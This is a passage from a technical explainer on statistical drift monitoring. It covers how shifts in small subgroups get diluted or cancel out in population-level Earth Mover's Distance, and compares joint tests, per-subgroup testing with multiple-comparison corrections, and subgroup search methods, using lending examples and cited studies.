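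*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) seems to contain the closest published test of dilution with the EMD on tabular data. The test uses seven public datasets, including network connections, mammograms and space shuttle telemetry. From each dataset, Asadi drew windows of up to 500 normal rows, then replaced a small share of the rows in half the windows with anomalies. One of the detectors was the sliced Wasserstein-1 distance, which averages the one-dimensional EMDs along many random directions through the data. Each of those EMDs follows the dilution identity for new arrivals, so their average does too.

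Asadi used ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance, to measure how well each detector separated contaminated windows from clean ones. With 20% anomalies, sliced Wasserstein and MMD both scored close to 1 on every dataset. With 2%, or ten rows in 500, their averages fell to 0.73 and 0.60. The signal at 2% is only a tenth as large as at 20%, while the noise from the normal rows is about the same. A simpler statistic, the share of rows that lie far from every known cluster of normal rows, averaged 0.86 at 2%. Anomalies are easy to detect with this statistic because they tend to lie outside the normal range, whereas the broker's household incomes would mostly look like ordinary incomes.

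More rows can compensate for dilution, but a test needs about 1/π² times as many to detect the same shift in a subgroup as in the whole population, because the signal shrinks in proportion to π and the sampling noise in proportion to 1/√n. An experiment by Pullu and colleagues on image data roughly fits this rule. They added noise to all, half or a tenth of the images in a sample and ran KS tests on each dimension. The tests detected the change from 50 images when all were noisy and from 200 when half were, as the rule predicts. When a tenth were noisy, the tests needed 10,000 images, twice the predicted 5,000. MMD did not detect the change in a tenth of the images at any sample size they tried, up to 1,000.

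Dilution also affects measures that use labels, because overall accuracy is an average over all rows. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024), Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues simulated loan applications in which the approval rule changed for only one subgroup. When that subgroup was 2% of the data, the model's accuracy within it fell to zero, but its overall accuracy fell by only about 2%. They then tested four standard detectors that track a model's errors, running 100 simulations for each subgroup size, half of them without drift. All four were nearly perfect when the subgroup was at least about 10% of the data, but none was satisfactory when it was much smaller. The false alarm rate hardly depended on the subgroup's size, so the poor results came from missed drift.

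## How subgroup shifts can cancel out, and what joint tests recover

Dilution shrinks a subgroup's shift in the population figure but never removes it. The shift disappears only if another subgroup moves in the opposite direction, as happens with the two regions in the lender's table.

### The mixture inequality

Divide the rows into subgroups numbered k = 1, 2 and so on, and suppose each subgroup keeps its share πₖ of the rows. Write Aₖ and Bₖ for the feature's cumulative distribution functions within subgroup k, before and after the change. The gap between the two population curves is a weighted sum of the gaps within the subgroups:

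F(x) − G(x) = Σₖ πₖ · (Aₖ(x) − Bₖ(x))

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Taking the area under both sides gives

population EMD ≤ Σₖ πₖ · EMDₖ

If each subgroup's share of the population stays fixed, the population EMD is at most the average of the subgroup EMDs, weighted by share. The dilution identity is the special case in which only one subgroup shifts.

Transport plans give the same result. If each subgroup follows its own optimal plan, the combined moves turn the old population into the new one, and the average distance moved equals the right-hand side. The population EMD is lower if a plan that ignores the subgroups moves the data a shorter average distance. *Federated Flow Matching* (2025) uses this argument for any number of features, with one of the two distributions held fixed. *Concave Statistical Utility Maximization Bandits via Influence-Function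 Gradients* (2026) cites the version in which both can vary, known as joint convexity.

The two sides are equal only when the subgroups' differences Aₖ(x) − Bₖ(x) never have opposite signs at the same x. This condition holds when every subgroup moves up. For example, if half of the applicants earn 5 thousand more and the other half earn 15 thousand more, the population EMD is 10 thousand. The condition can also hold when subgroups move in opposite directions. Suppose half of the applicants are students whose incomes rise from 15 to 20 thousand, and the other half are managers whose incomes fall from 150 to 140 thousand. The population EMD is 7.5 thousand, the average of 5 and 10, because opposite shifts cancel only where they cross the same values, and these two affect different parts of the income range.

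*Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) proves that if no subgroup has moved by more than some distance, neither has the population. So if the shares are fixed and the population's normalised EMD is 0.2, at least one subgroup has moved by 0.2 or more. But a population EMD of zero doesn't limit how far the subgroups have moved.

### Full and partial cancellation

Suppose half of a lender's applicants come through branches and are all aged 40, and the other half apply online and are all aged 60. Later, the branch applicants are all 60 and the online applicants are all 40. Each group's EMD is 20 years. The age column still has half its rows at 40 and half at 60, so the population EMD is 0.

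Cancellation is usually only partial. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same normal distribution of incomes, and one group rises by 0.4 standard deviations while the other falls by 0.4. The population mean stays the same, but the standard deviation grows by about 8%. The normalised EMD for the population is 0.063, about a sixth of the 0.4 that a separate check of either group would give. If both groups had risen by 0.4, the population EMD would also have been 0.4.

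When two groups shift by a small δ standard deviations in opposite directions, the population EMD is about 0.4 · δ². Halving the shift cuts the EMD to a quarter, so shifts of 0.2 give only 0.016. To reach the usual threshold of 0.1, each group has to move about half a standard deviation, compared with 0.1 standard deviations if they move together. A permutation test would probably detect the EMD of 0.063 with 10,000 rows in each sample, but with 1,000 rows the shift would be hard to tell from chance.

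*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026) reports differences of this kind in real data, though between two populations rather than two dates. In a heart disease dataset, men have a much higher rate of disease than women overall, but the gap is wider at ages 45 to 55 and narrower at 56 to 62. In wage data, one subgroup defined by age and education has almost the same wage distribution as everyone else, although men's and women's wages within it differ significantly. These examples make partial cancellation plausible in drift monitoring, but they don't measure how often subgroups drift in opposite directions over time.

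### When the subgroup shares change

The mixture inequality requires fixed shares. Suppose branch applicants are again 40 and online applicants 60, with half of the rows each. Later the branch applicants are 42 and the online applicants 62, but branches now supply 60% of applications. The mean age is still 50, because 0.6 × 42 + 0.4 × 62 = 50. A monitor that compares means would find nothing, but the cumulative curves differ:

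| Age range | Reference share at or below | Current share at or below | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 42 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| 42 to 60 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 |
| 60 to 62 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |

The EMD is 3.6 years, which is higher than the EMD of either subgroup (2 years). The reference ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, so the normalised EMD is 0.36, well above the usual threshold.

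Changed shares can raise the population figure even if no subgroup changes at all. If the branch applicants stay at 40, the online applicants stay at 60, and the shares go from 50/50 to 60/40, a tenth of the mass moves 20 years. The EMD is 2 years, or 0.2 after normalisation. For two subgroups, the general rule is

population EMD = |change in share| × EMD between the two subgroups

With more subgroups, *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (2025) proves an upper limit on the Earth Mover's Distance that changes in subgroup share can produce. The limit is half the sum of the absolute changes in share, multiplied by the largest distance between any two subgroups. In the example, the groups are two standard deviations apart, so a change of only five percentage points in the branch share is enough to trigger an alarm.

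Such an alarm correctly detects a change in the column, and a new mix of applicants can lower a model's overall accuracy. But the alarm does not show that people within the groups have changed. To separate the two effects, a team can weight the current rows so that each subgroup has its reference share, then recompute the EMD. In the example with a constant mean, the reweighted EMD is 2 years, which is the shift within the groups. The change in shares alone also gives 2 years, but the total is 3.6 instead of 4 because the two effects partly cancel.

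A change in shares can also hide a shift within a subgroup. Suppose all northern applicants earn 40 thousand, all southern ones earn 60 thousand, and each region has half of the applicants. If a fifth of the southerners move north and keep their incomes, the average northern income rises from 40 to about 43 thousand, while the income column stays the same. The region column changes, with an EMD of 0.10. Teams that monitor subgroups should therefore track each one's share as well as its values.

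### A change in how features depend on each other

Sometimes a subgroup has clearly shifted, but no column has changed, including the columns that define the subgroup. For a feature X and a region R, the joint distribution is

P(X, R) = P(R) · P(X | R)

If P(R) stays the same but P(X | R) changes, the joint distribution must change too. If P(X) also stays the same, both marginal distributions are unchanged, so only the dependence between the two features can differ. Statisticians call this part of a joint distribution the copula. In the lender's table, with North coded as 0 and South as 1, the correlation between region and income goes from 0.52 to −0.52.

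Comparing correlations for every pair of columns would catch this change but not every change in dependence. For example, suppose three yes/no columns record whether an applicant owns a home, has a job and has had a previous loan. In the reference sample, each column is "yes" for half the applicants and the three are independent. In the current sample, applicants have had a previous loan exactly when they own a home or have a job but not both. Each column is still half "yes" and every pair of columns is still independent, but among employed homeowners, the share with a previous loan has fallen from 50% to zero.

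To detect all such changes, a test has to compare whole rows.

### The Earth Mover's Distance between whole rows

The transport definition of the EMD works for any number of columns. To apply it, a team puts the columns on a common scale, treats each row as a point in a space with one dimension per column, and finds the plan that moves the old points onto the new ones with the smallest average distance.

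In the example where branch and online applicants trade ages, subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns the ages 40 and 60 into −1 and 1, and the codes for branch and online also become −1 and 1. The reference rows are then at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the current rows are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). These points are the corners of a square with sides of length 2, so every reference row is 2 away from both current positions. The joint EMD is therefore 2, although each column's own EMD is 0.

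This result depends on how far apart the team places the two groups. If branch and online were only 0.5 apart, the optimal plan would switch everyone's group without changing their age, and the joint EMD would be 0.5. If the groups were more than 2 apart, the joint EMD would stay at 2, the average of the two groups' own normalised EMDs. In general, when shares are fixed, placing the groups far enough apart raises the joint EMD to the right-hand side of the mixture inequality.

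The main problem is sampling noise. With n rows of data, the noise in a single column usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For continuous data with three or more columns (d), Weed and Bach (2017) show in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that it shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d). With ten columns, halving the noise takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many rows, an increase that would reduce the noise in a single column about 32-fold. The textbook *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) calls this the curse of dimensionality and notes that the rate cannot be improved in general.

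Real tables may be less difficult than their column count suggests, because Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which is low when a few underlying quantities largely determine all the columns. Panaretos and Zemel add that for discrete data the rate does not depend on the number of columns. This helps little when there are many columns, because even ten yes/no columns have 1,024 possible combinations, and a sample needs many more rows than that to estimate the share of each. The joint EMD also can't be computed by sorting, so it is slow to compute for large samples.

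### Sliced Wasserstein

The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids both problems by turning the joint comparison into many one-dimensional ones:

1. Put the columns on a common scale.
2. Draw a random direction, which is a list of weights, one per column, whose squares add up to 1.
3. Replace each row with the weighted sum of its values.
4. Compute the ordinary EMD between the reference sums and the current sums by sorting.
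5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many directions and average the results.

For the applicants who trade ages, a direction with all its weight on age gives an EMD of 0. With equal weights of 0.71 on age and group, the reference sums are −1.41 and 1.41, while both current sums are 0, so the EMD is 1.41. The average EMD over all directions is 0.75. Peyré explains that the distributions of all possible weighted sums determine the joint distribution, so in principle any change in the joint distribution makes the sliced distance greater than zero.

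Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, combine the sliced Wasserstein distance with a permutation test. They prove that the smallest sliced distance the test can reliably detect shrinks at a rate of 1/√n whatever the number of columns, provided the number of directions grows in proportion to the number of rows, n. With 60 columns and only 50 rows in each sample, the test's false alarm rate was between 4.8% and 5.0%, against a target of 5%. The test performed consistently well when two of 60 columns became more variable and when 15% of a sample of handwritten sixes were replaced by nines. But all their experiments changed some marginal distributions, so none tested full cancellation.

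Slicing also works less well with many columns. *Relation-Aware Slicing in Cross-Domain Alignment* (2025) notes that random directions in high dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular to one another. Most random directions are therefore also nearly perpendicular to the drift, and give little weight to the columns involved. The table shows the average distance for normally distributed features when one column rises by one standard deviation, and when two columns go from a correlation of 1 to −1. The other columns are independent and don't change.

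| Number of columns | One column rises | A correlation flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The distance for a flipped correlation falls faster, because the flip shows up only in directions that give substantial weight to both columns. With 100 columns and no drift, each sample needs about 33,000 rows before the expected distance falls to 0.01. The max-sliced distance instead uses only the direction with the largest EMD. This avoids averaging over uninformative directions, but searching for the best direction also picks up chance differences, so the max-sliced distance needs its own permutation test.

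### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD compares rows by similarity instead of transport. The usual measure of similarity, the Gaussian kernel, is 1 for two identical rows and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The test has four steps:

1. Average the similarity over all pairs of reference rows.
2. Do the same for all pairs of current rows.
3. Average the similarity over all pairs of one reference row and one current row.
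4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result is the squared MMD.

If the samples come from the same distribution, rows are on average as similar across the samples as within them, and the squared MMD is close to zero. For the applicants who trade ages, a kernel might give a similarity of 0.37 for rows at neighbouring corners of the square and 0.14 for rows at opposite corners. The average similarity is then 0.57 within each sample and 0.37 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40. Shuffling the reference and current labels gives a p-value, as it does for the EMD.

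The kernel's width sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the kernel is too wide, all rows look alike, and if it is too narrow, each row resembles only itself. A common rule sets the width to the median distance between rows. Tran and Schreuder found that this rule made the Gaussian kernel too wide for one of their tests, where a different kernel did best.

A poorly designed joint test can miss even a simple shift. In drift experiments on the public census dataset, Singh changed only the age column, raising it by up to 20 years over ten days. With the largest shift, one-column KS tests raised an alarm on 90% of the drift days, a classifier on 46%, and MMD on none. The joint tests did worse partly because 13 of the 14 columns did not change. Scaling may matter even more. Singh describes no rescaling of the columns, and one of them is a survey weight that runs into the hundreds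 of thousands. Next to values that large, a difference of 20 years hardly affects the distance between two rows.

### A classifier that separates old rows from new

A classifier can also serve as a joint test. The team labels the reference rows 0 and the current rows 1, trains a model on some of them to predict this label, and measures its ROC-AUC on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, the model can do no better than chance, so the ROC-AUC should be near 0.5. AutoGluon's *Components*, the documentation of an open-source machine learning library, describes a version that by default holds back 30% of the rows for testing, uses 1,000 permutations and reports a shift if the p-value is below 0.01. It also lists the features that contributed most, which gives the team a place to start investigating.

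The type of model determines which changes the test can find. Logistic regression, a common choice, adds up a separate score for each column. If branch applicants go from age 40 to 60 and online applicants go from 60 to 40, the old and new pairs of combinations both contain the same two ages and the same two groups. Their total scores are therefore equal, and no cut-off can put both old combinations on one side and both new ones on the other. Adding a column for the product of age and group would solve the problem, but the team would have to know which product to add.

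A decision tree can represent the change but may not find it, because it usually picks one split at a time. Splitting by age or group alone leaves equal numbers of old and new rows on each side, so the tree has no basis for choosing its first split. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) finds that random forests, which combine many trees, do very well when marginal distributions change, even in only a few columns. When mostly the dependence changes, the forests still have some power, but kernel tests such as MMD may be preferable.

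Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, tested full cancellation by simulating two columns whose dependence changed while their marginal distributions did not. They added three columns of noise and ran each setting 500 times. One-column KS tests performed close to chance. Random forests did similarly poorly when the two columns were normal and their correlation changed sign, but the kernel methods did not. In the survey's 2023 preprint, logistic regression also performed close to chance. In a second dataset, made of overlapping squares, random forests outperformed one of the kernel methods when the drift was small and the windows had 150 rows, because the change was in corners that trees can easily isolate.

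Hinder and colleagues found that all the detectors got worse as they added columns that did not drift. For changes in dependence, they suggest combining one-column and joint detectors. A lender could sensibly keep the EMD for each column and add one kernel test on the features its model relies on most. The kernel test would cover changes in dependence among those features, while the EMDs would detect simple shifts and show which columns they are in.

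### A test on 137.5 million rows

The largest published test of these methods, by Pullu and colleagues, used the Trendyol table, which feeds a live recommendation system. Of the table's 158 single-number columns, 148 contained only zeros and were unusable. The tests used 11 columns, including a label.

The table had no real outcomes, so Pullu and colleagues made labels from the features using two rules. One rule marked a collection of products as positive if it had any visual similarity to its starting product, and the other did so if it had any similarity in text. The two rules disagreed on 57% of rows. Labels followed the visual rule for the first 60% of the data, then some switched to the text rule, with no change to the feature values.

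They divided the data into 50 consecutive parts of about 2.75 million rows each and compared each part with 100,000 reference rows. Ordinary MMD compares every pair of rows, which is impractical at this size, so they used an approximation called random Fourier features. It computes 200 random wave-shaped functions of each row, averages them over each sample and compares the averages. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of rows instead of its square. They tested four patterns of drift (sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring), each in a strong and a weak version, and the table gives averages over the four patterns. The true positive rate is the share of parts with drift that set off an alarm, and the false positive rate is the same share for parts without added drift.

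| Test | True positives, strong drift | False positives, strong drift | True positives, weak drift | False positives, weak drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random features | 80.4% | 3.2% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 82.7% | 10.2% | 13.7% | 9.7% |

MMD detected 95% of the parts with strong sudden drift but only 71% of those with gradual and incremental drift, where the first affected parts had changed little. MMD took 2.7 seconds per part, and sliced Wasserstein took 5.5.

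The difference in false positives reflects the thresholds more than the distances. Pullu and colleagues set the MMD threshold from parts without drift, but used a fixed threshold of 0.05 for sliced Wasserstein. In a separate check on image data with no drift, that fixed threshold gave false alarms in at least half of the comparisons. Even MMD's 3.2% false-positive rate probably overstates its errors. In most scenarios, it comes from a single alarm among the 29 drift-free parts, and one of those parts had an MMD about 20 times the average. The product collections in that part did differ, with 19% more items on average and similarity scores 11% to 13% lower, so the alarm was arguably correct.

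Three other tests raised alarms almost everywhere, with or without drift. For the one-column KS tests, the cause was two identifier columns with huge numbers of distinct values. The reference rows came from the start of one table and the current rows from successive parts of another, so their identifiers differed systematically. The resulting KS statistic was about 0.20 regardless of drift, compared with 0.06 for the label column, which had changed. An EMD monitor could raise the same false alarms, so teams should leave out identifiers and draw both samples the same way.

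The results are weaker evidence on cancellation than the size of the table suggests. The text rule labels 45% of rows positive and the visual rule 22%, so the switch also changed the share of positive labels, and a check of the label column alone could in principle have found it. The tests also used the label, whereas a classifier given only the features misses a pure change in the label rule, as *What Changed?* (2026) points out. Each scenario ran only once, and most had 21 drifted parts, so the 95% rate for sudden drift has a confidence interval from 77% to 99%.

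A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to a test of cancellation. It used 20 artificial data streams in which the rule for the label changed but the distribution of the features did not. Sliced Wasserstein and both versions of MMD detected the change in every stream. KS tests run on one column at a time, including the label, missed every change in two of the five families of streams. Pullu and colleagues caution that they did not separate the effect of the label's own distribution from that of its dependence on the features.

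### Why joint tests still miss small subgroups

The weak drift in the Trendyol study is mainly a case of dilution. In fully affected parts of the data, 45% of rows followed the new rule under strong drift, but only 2.5% did under weak drift. MMD was therefore 18 times smaller under weak drift, and squared MMD, which the test used, was 324 times smaller. Even with 2.75 million rows in each part, sampling noise and ordinary differences between parts hid the remaining signal. Detection becomes reliable somewhere between the two strengths, but Pullu and colleagues did not test intermediate ones.

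Joint tests address cancellation, but they don't stop unaffected rows from diluting a shift. When all branch and online applicants swap ages, the joint EMD is 2 and the age column's EMD is 0. If the swap involves only 5% of the rows and the columns keep the same scale, the joint EMD falls to 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, which sampling noise alone can easily exceed in a table with many columns.

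## Measuring drift inside subgroups and searching for the affected one

A team can avoid dilution and cancellation by splitting the rows into subgroups before computing the distance. The monitor then compares each subgroup's reference rows with its current rows, one feature at a time, using the same sorting and pairing as before. In the lender's table, the population EMD for income is zero, but the EMD within each region is 10 thousand. The income column has a standard deviation of 9.6 thousand, so the normalised EMD in each region is 1.04, about ten times the usual threshold.

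The team has to choose which standard deviation to divide the distance by. Using the column's standard deviation keeps readings comparable between subgroups, while using the subgroup's own shows how unusual a change is for its members. A small subgroup's standard deviation is uncertain, by about 7% with 100 normally distributed rows.

### What splitting gains

Suppose each sample has n rows, a subgroup has a share π of them, and its values move by an average of Δ while all other rows stay the same. By the dilution identity, the population EMD is πΔ. Sampling noise in the population figure is c/√n, where c depends on the shape and spread of the feature. Within the subgroup, the EMD is Δ, but only πn rows remain in each sample, so the noise rises to c/√(πn) if the subgroup is as spread out as the population. The ratios of signal to noise are

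population: πΔ ÷ (c/√n) = π · Δ√n/c

subgroup: Δ ÷ (c/√(πn)) = √π · Δ√n/c

The second ratio is 1/√π times the first, so splitting raises the ratio by a factor of about 2.2 for a 20% subgroup, 4.5 for a 5% subgroup and 10 for a 1% subgroup.

With 1,000 rows in each sample, the population EMD could hardly distinguish the broker's switch to household income from chance. Among the broker's 50 rows in each sample, the EMD is 30 thousand. If these incomes have the same standard deviation as the whole column, the expected noise is only about 5 thousand, so the broker's error is obvious.

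Testing within the subgroup also requires fewer rows. To detect a shift in a 5% subgroup, a population test needs about 400 times as many rows as it would if everyone had shifted, while a test within the subgroup needs only 20 times as many. The gain is larger when the subgroup varies less than the population. For students whose incomes have a quarter of the column's standard deviation, the noise is a quarter as large, so the gain at a 5% share is about 18 times.

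These gains depend on where the rows are split. If a lender splits its applications into four equal regions and the broker works equally in all of them, the broker still supplies 5% of each region's rows, so the signal in each region is no stronger but the noise has doubled. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar pattern with detectors that track a model's errors. Separate detectors for clusters of similar rows revealed regional drift that a single global detector diluted. Detectors for random or arbitrary divisions of the rows were less effective, so the benefit did not come merely from having more detectors.

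### A separate limit for each subgroup

The usual threshold of 0.1 is too low for small subgroups. The table assumes a normally distributed feature, 10,000 rows in each sample and a subgroup with the same spread as the population. All distances are in standard deviations.

| Subgroup share | Rows in each sample | Expected EMD without drift | Shift needed for a population EMD of 0.1 | Shift detectable within the subgroup |
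|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.18 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.26 | 20 | 0.56 |

The last column gives the shift that an ordinary test of the difference in means would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. The shift would have to be slightly larger for a permutation test on the EMD to detect it as often.

With 100 rows in each sample, the difference in means alone exceeds 0.1 by chance in 48% of comparisons, so the EMD exceeds 0.1 at least as often. To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold has to depend on the subgroup's size. It would have to be at least 0.28 with 100 rows, but could be as low as about 0.06 with 2,000.

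Each subgroup therefore needs its own null distribution, meaning the distances that chance produces when nothing has changed. A permutation test can estimate this distribution if it shuffles the reference and current labels only among the subgroup's rows. Alternatively, the team can set limits from the subgroup's distances over many past weeks. An alarm should also require a minimum distance, as it does for the whole population.

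### Correcting for many comparisons

Twenty subgroups and 50 columns make 1,000 comparisons. At a 5% significance level, these would produce an average of 50 false alarms per run if nothing had drifted. The Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold to 0.00005, and reaching it takes at least 19,999 shuffles per comparison.

The correction reduces statistical power less than one might expect from these figures. With 500 rows in each sample, the smallest detectable shift rises from 0.18 standard deviations for one comparison to 0.31 for 1,000 and 0.40 for a million. Large chance differences are so rare that a modest increase in the limit rules out most of them. For a 5% subgroup, the 4.5-fold gain from splitting easily outweighs the loss from correcting for 1,000 comparisons. For a subgroup with half the rows, the gain is only 1.4-fold, so splitting is mainly useful when shifts in different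 subgroups cancel out.

Shuffling the whole table at once needs fewer shuffles. After each shuffle, the monitor recomputes all 1,000 distances, divides each by its expected noise and records the largest result. After 999 shuffles, the team raises an alarm only for real distances that, scaled the same way, exceed the 95th percentile of these maxima. This also accounts for correlated columns and overlapping subgroups, which Bonferroni treats as separate chances of error.

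A team that can tolerate some false alarms could control the false discovery rate instead. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, a method for finding subgroups where a classifier performs unusually well or badly, use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction because it remains valid however the tests depend on one another. It sorts the m p-values and compares the k-th smallest with

0.05 · k / (m · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m))

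With 1,000 comparisons, the sum in the denominator is about 7.5. The limit for the smallest p-value is therefore stricter than under Bonferroni, but the limit loosens as more comparisons show strong evidence of drift.

Overlapping subgroups can also make a report repetitive. If all northern incomes rise, then northerners under 40, northern homeowners and northern homeowners under 40 will probably all trigger alarms. Siegl and colleagues offer a scoring option that subtracts from a subgroup's score the best score of any broader subgroup containing it. A narrow subgroup then ranks highly only if it scores well above all the broader ones.

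The correction also affects how small a subgroup the team can usefully monitor. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation 80% of the time takes about 63 rows in each sample for a single comparison, and about 190 with a correction for 1,000 comparisons. A lender with 100 applications a day would need 95 days to collect 190 rows from a subgroup that makes up 2% of applications. The team can use a longer window for such subgroups, which delays detection, or merge similar ones, which brings back some dilution. If a subgroup is absent from one of the samples, its EMD can't be computed, and the monitor should report the change in the subgroup's share instead.

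### Confirming a finding on fresh rows

The most extreme of many readings usually overstates the shift, because it is partly extreme by chance. The standard remedy is to search in one part of the data and test in another. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) describes a version that retests only the patterns that pass the first test, so the correction has to cover only those. In the example with 1,000 comparisons and no drift, about 50 would pass at the 5% level in the first half. The required p-value in the second half could then be 0.05/50, or 0.001, instead of 0.00005.

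The second half still needs that correction, because repeating the 50 tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false findings on average. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) makes this point and adds that the smaller samples weaken both tests. In its example, the test on each half has an 87% chance of detecting a real effect, so both tests detect it about 76% of the time.

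Siegl and colleagues compare each subgroup they find with 1,000 random subsets of the validation data, matched for size and class balance. To measure drift this way, each random subset would need the same numbers of reference and current rows as the subgroup. If everyone's income rises by 10%, a test that shuffles the reference and current labels within each subgroup would flag most subgroups, since all of them have drifted. A comparison with random subsets would flag only the subgroups that had changed unusually much, which is more useful for finding the source of a local problem.

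The team can also wait for next week's data instead of splitting this week's. But if they reuse the old reference rows and the subgroup's 100 reference incomes happen to be unusually low, next week's comparison will show the same false rise. The team should therefore hold back part of the reference sample for confirmation. Waiting also risks missing a brief shift that ends before the new rows arrive.

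### Choosing what defines a subgroup

A subgroup should not depend on the feature the team is monitoring. Among applicants aged 30 to 40, the EMD for age can never exceed 10 years, because every age in both samples lies within that range, and it is often far lower. Suppose the reference ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and the current applicants are all five years older, spread evenly from 25 to 65. The EMD for the whole population is 5 years. Within the 30-to-40 band, the EMD is zero because ages are spread evenly in both samples. People have left the top of the band, and others have entered at the bottom.

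Splitting by a feature closely related to the monitored one causes a milder version of this problem. For example, a split by years of work experience would hide part of a shift in age. Clusters are also risky if the monitored feature helped form them, because a row whose value changes enough will join another cluster. Region, broker, application channel and product are usually safer choices.

Comparing the top tenth of incomes in one sample with the top tenth in the other is valid, even though income defines both groups, because each sample has its own cutoff. The EMD is an average of gaps between matching quantiles, so this comparison measures how much the highest incomes contribute to it.

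### Searching when nobody has named the subgroup

A list of important subgroups helps only if the affected one is on it. A lender that monitors age groups and regions would miss the broker. Ten attributes with four values each define 40 subgroups with one condition, 720 with two, and almost 10 million with any number of conditions.

Checking all the one- and two-condition subgroups takes less computation than their number suggests. Each attribute, or pair of attributes, puts every row in exactly one subgroup, so 760 subgroups take only 55 passes over each column. This is probably the best first search for many teams. It becomes impractical with more conditions because the computation grows and most of the subgroups contain hardly any rows.

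Locating drift generally takes more data than detecting it. Ba simulated drift in two of a variable's five categories. With 500 rows in each sample, the test decisively rejected the hypothesis of no drift, but the localisation procedure identified exactly the right two categories only 61% of the time. The figure rose to 83% with 1,000 rows and 98% with 5,000. Finding a subgroup among millions is harder than choosing among five categories, so a short window may contain enough data to detect drift but not to locate the affected subgroup.

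Search methods also differ in what they locate. Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Shift Localization Network*, train a neural network to identify the columns responsible for a shift, so a lender using it would still not know which applicants the shift affects. Singh and colleagues' SHIFT and the tool DriftInspector look for subgroups in which a model's performance has fallen, so they need labels.

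Without labels, a simple approach is to train a decision tree to separate old rows from new. Each leaf of the tree is a subgroup, and a leaf with mostly new rows marks a kind of applicant that has become more common. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* that groups formed without using which rows are new may not match the drift, but a method that uses this information can't test the groups on the same rows, and few fresh rows remain for each group.

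Their alternative scores individual rows, so it does not need groups. It trains a classifier on a random sample of the rows to tell the two periods apart, then scores the rows left out. A left-out row gets a low p-value if its score for belonging to one of the two periods is unusually low compared with the scores of the other left-out rows. The method repeats this many times and takes the median p-value for each row. With a suitable classifier, it outperformed the other methods on three image datasets. On the hardest dataset, every method needed 500 images, 98 of them affected (about 20%), to do better than chance. The paper leaves the case of few affected rows to future work. The method outputs a list of rows, so an analyst would still have to work out what they have in common.

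### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD) finds the combination of attributes whose share of the rows differs most between two samples. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, define it as

MSD = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

Here S is any subgroup that a list of conditions can describe, such as "northern, female and under 30", and P(S) and Q(S) are its shares of the two samples. An MSD of 0.05 means that no such subgroup's share differs by more than five percentage points.

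The lender's table has an MSD of 0.17 when the attributes are region and income, because northern applicants who earn 30 thousand go from a sixth of the rows to none. The MSD is zero when region is the only attribute, so MSD can detect the cancelling shifts only if income is one of the attributes. Numerical features such as income must first be divided into bins.

MSD compares how common subgroups are, not how far values move within them. If the northerners who earned 30 thousand had gone to 400 thousand instead of moving up by 10 thousand, there would still be no northerners left earning 30 thousand. MSD also doesn't detect shifts within a bin.

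Dilution also affects MSD. If only a subgroup with a share π of all rows changes, the share of rows that meet any given combination of conditions can change by at most π. For the broker, the limit is 0.05, and a realistic value is lower. If the broker's incomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 thousand, the combination "this broker, and income above 50 thousand" goes from about 1.1% of all rows to 3.9%, a difference of less than 0.03. With 10,000 rows in each sample, the largest difference arising by chance among thousands of big subgroups could be about as large.

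The main advantage of MSD is that the number of rows it needs grows slowly with the number of attributes. Němeček and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true MSD is no more than the measured one plus

4 · √((2d + ln(2/δ)) / (2N))

where d is the number of yes/no attributes and N is the number of rows in the smaller sample. An attribute with several values becomes several yes/no attributes, such as "North or not" and "South or not". A rule can require each of these to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so there are at most 3ᵈ subgroups. The error in the worst of them depends on the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to d. The same logarithm makes it fairly cheap to correct for many comparisons.

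For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, the formula requires about 78,000 rows with 10 yes/no attributes and 142,000 with 20. Its constants are conservative, so real data may need far fewer rows, but the margin is still as large as the broker's entire share.

Němeček and colleagues find the subgroup with integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each condition has a variable that is 1 if the rule includes it and 0 if not. Constraints make a row count as a member only if it meets every included condition, and the program maximises the difference between the shares of the two samples that belong to the subgroup. The solver can prove that its answer is the best without listing every subgroup. In the experiments, a subgroup needed at least ten rows, which is enough to rule out the most extreme coincidences but far too few for a reliable EMD within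 the subgroup.

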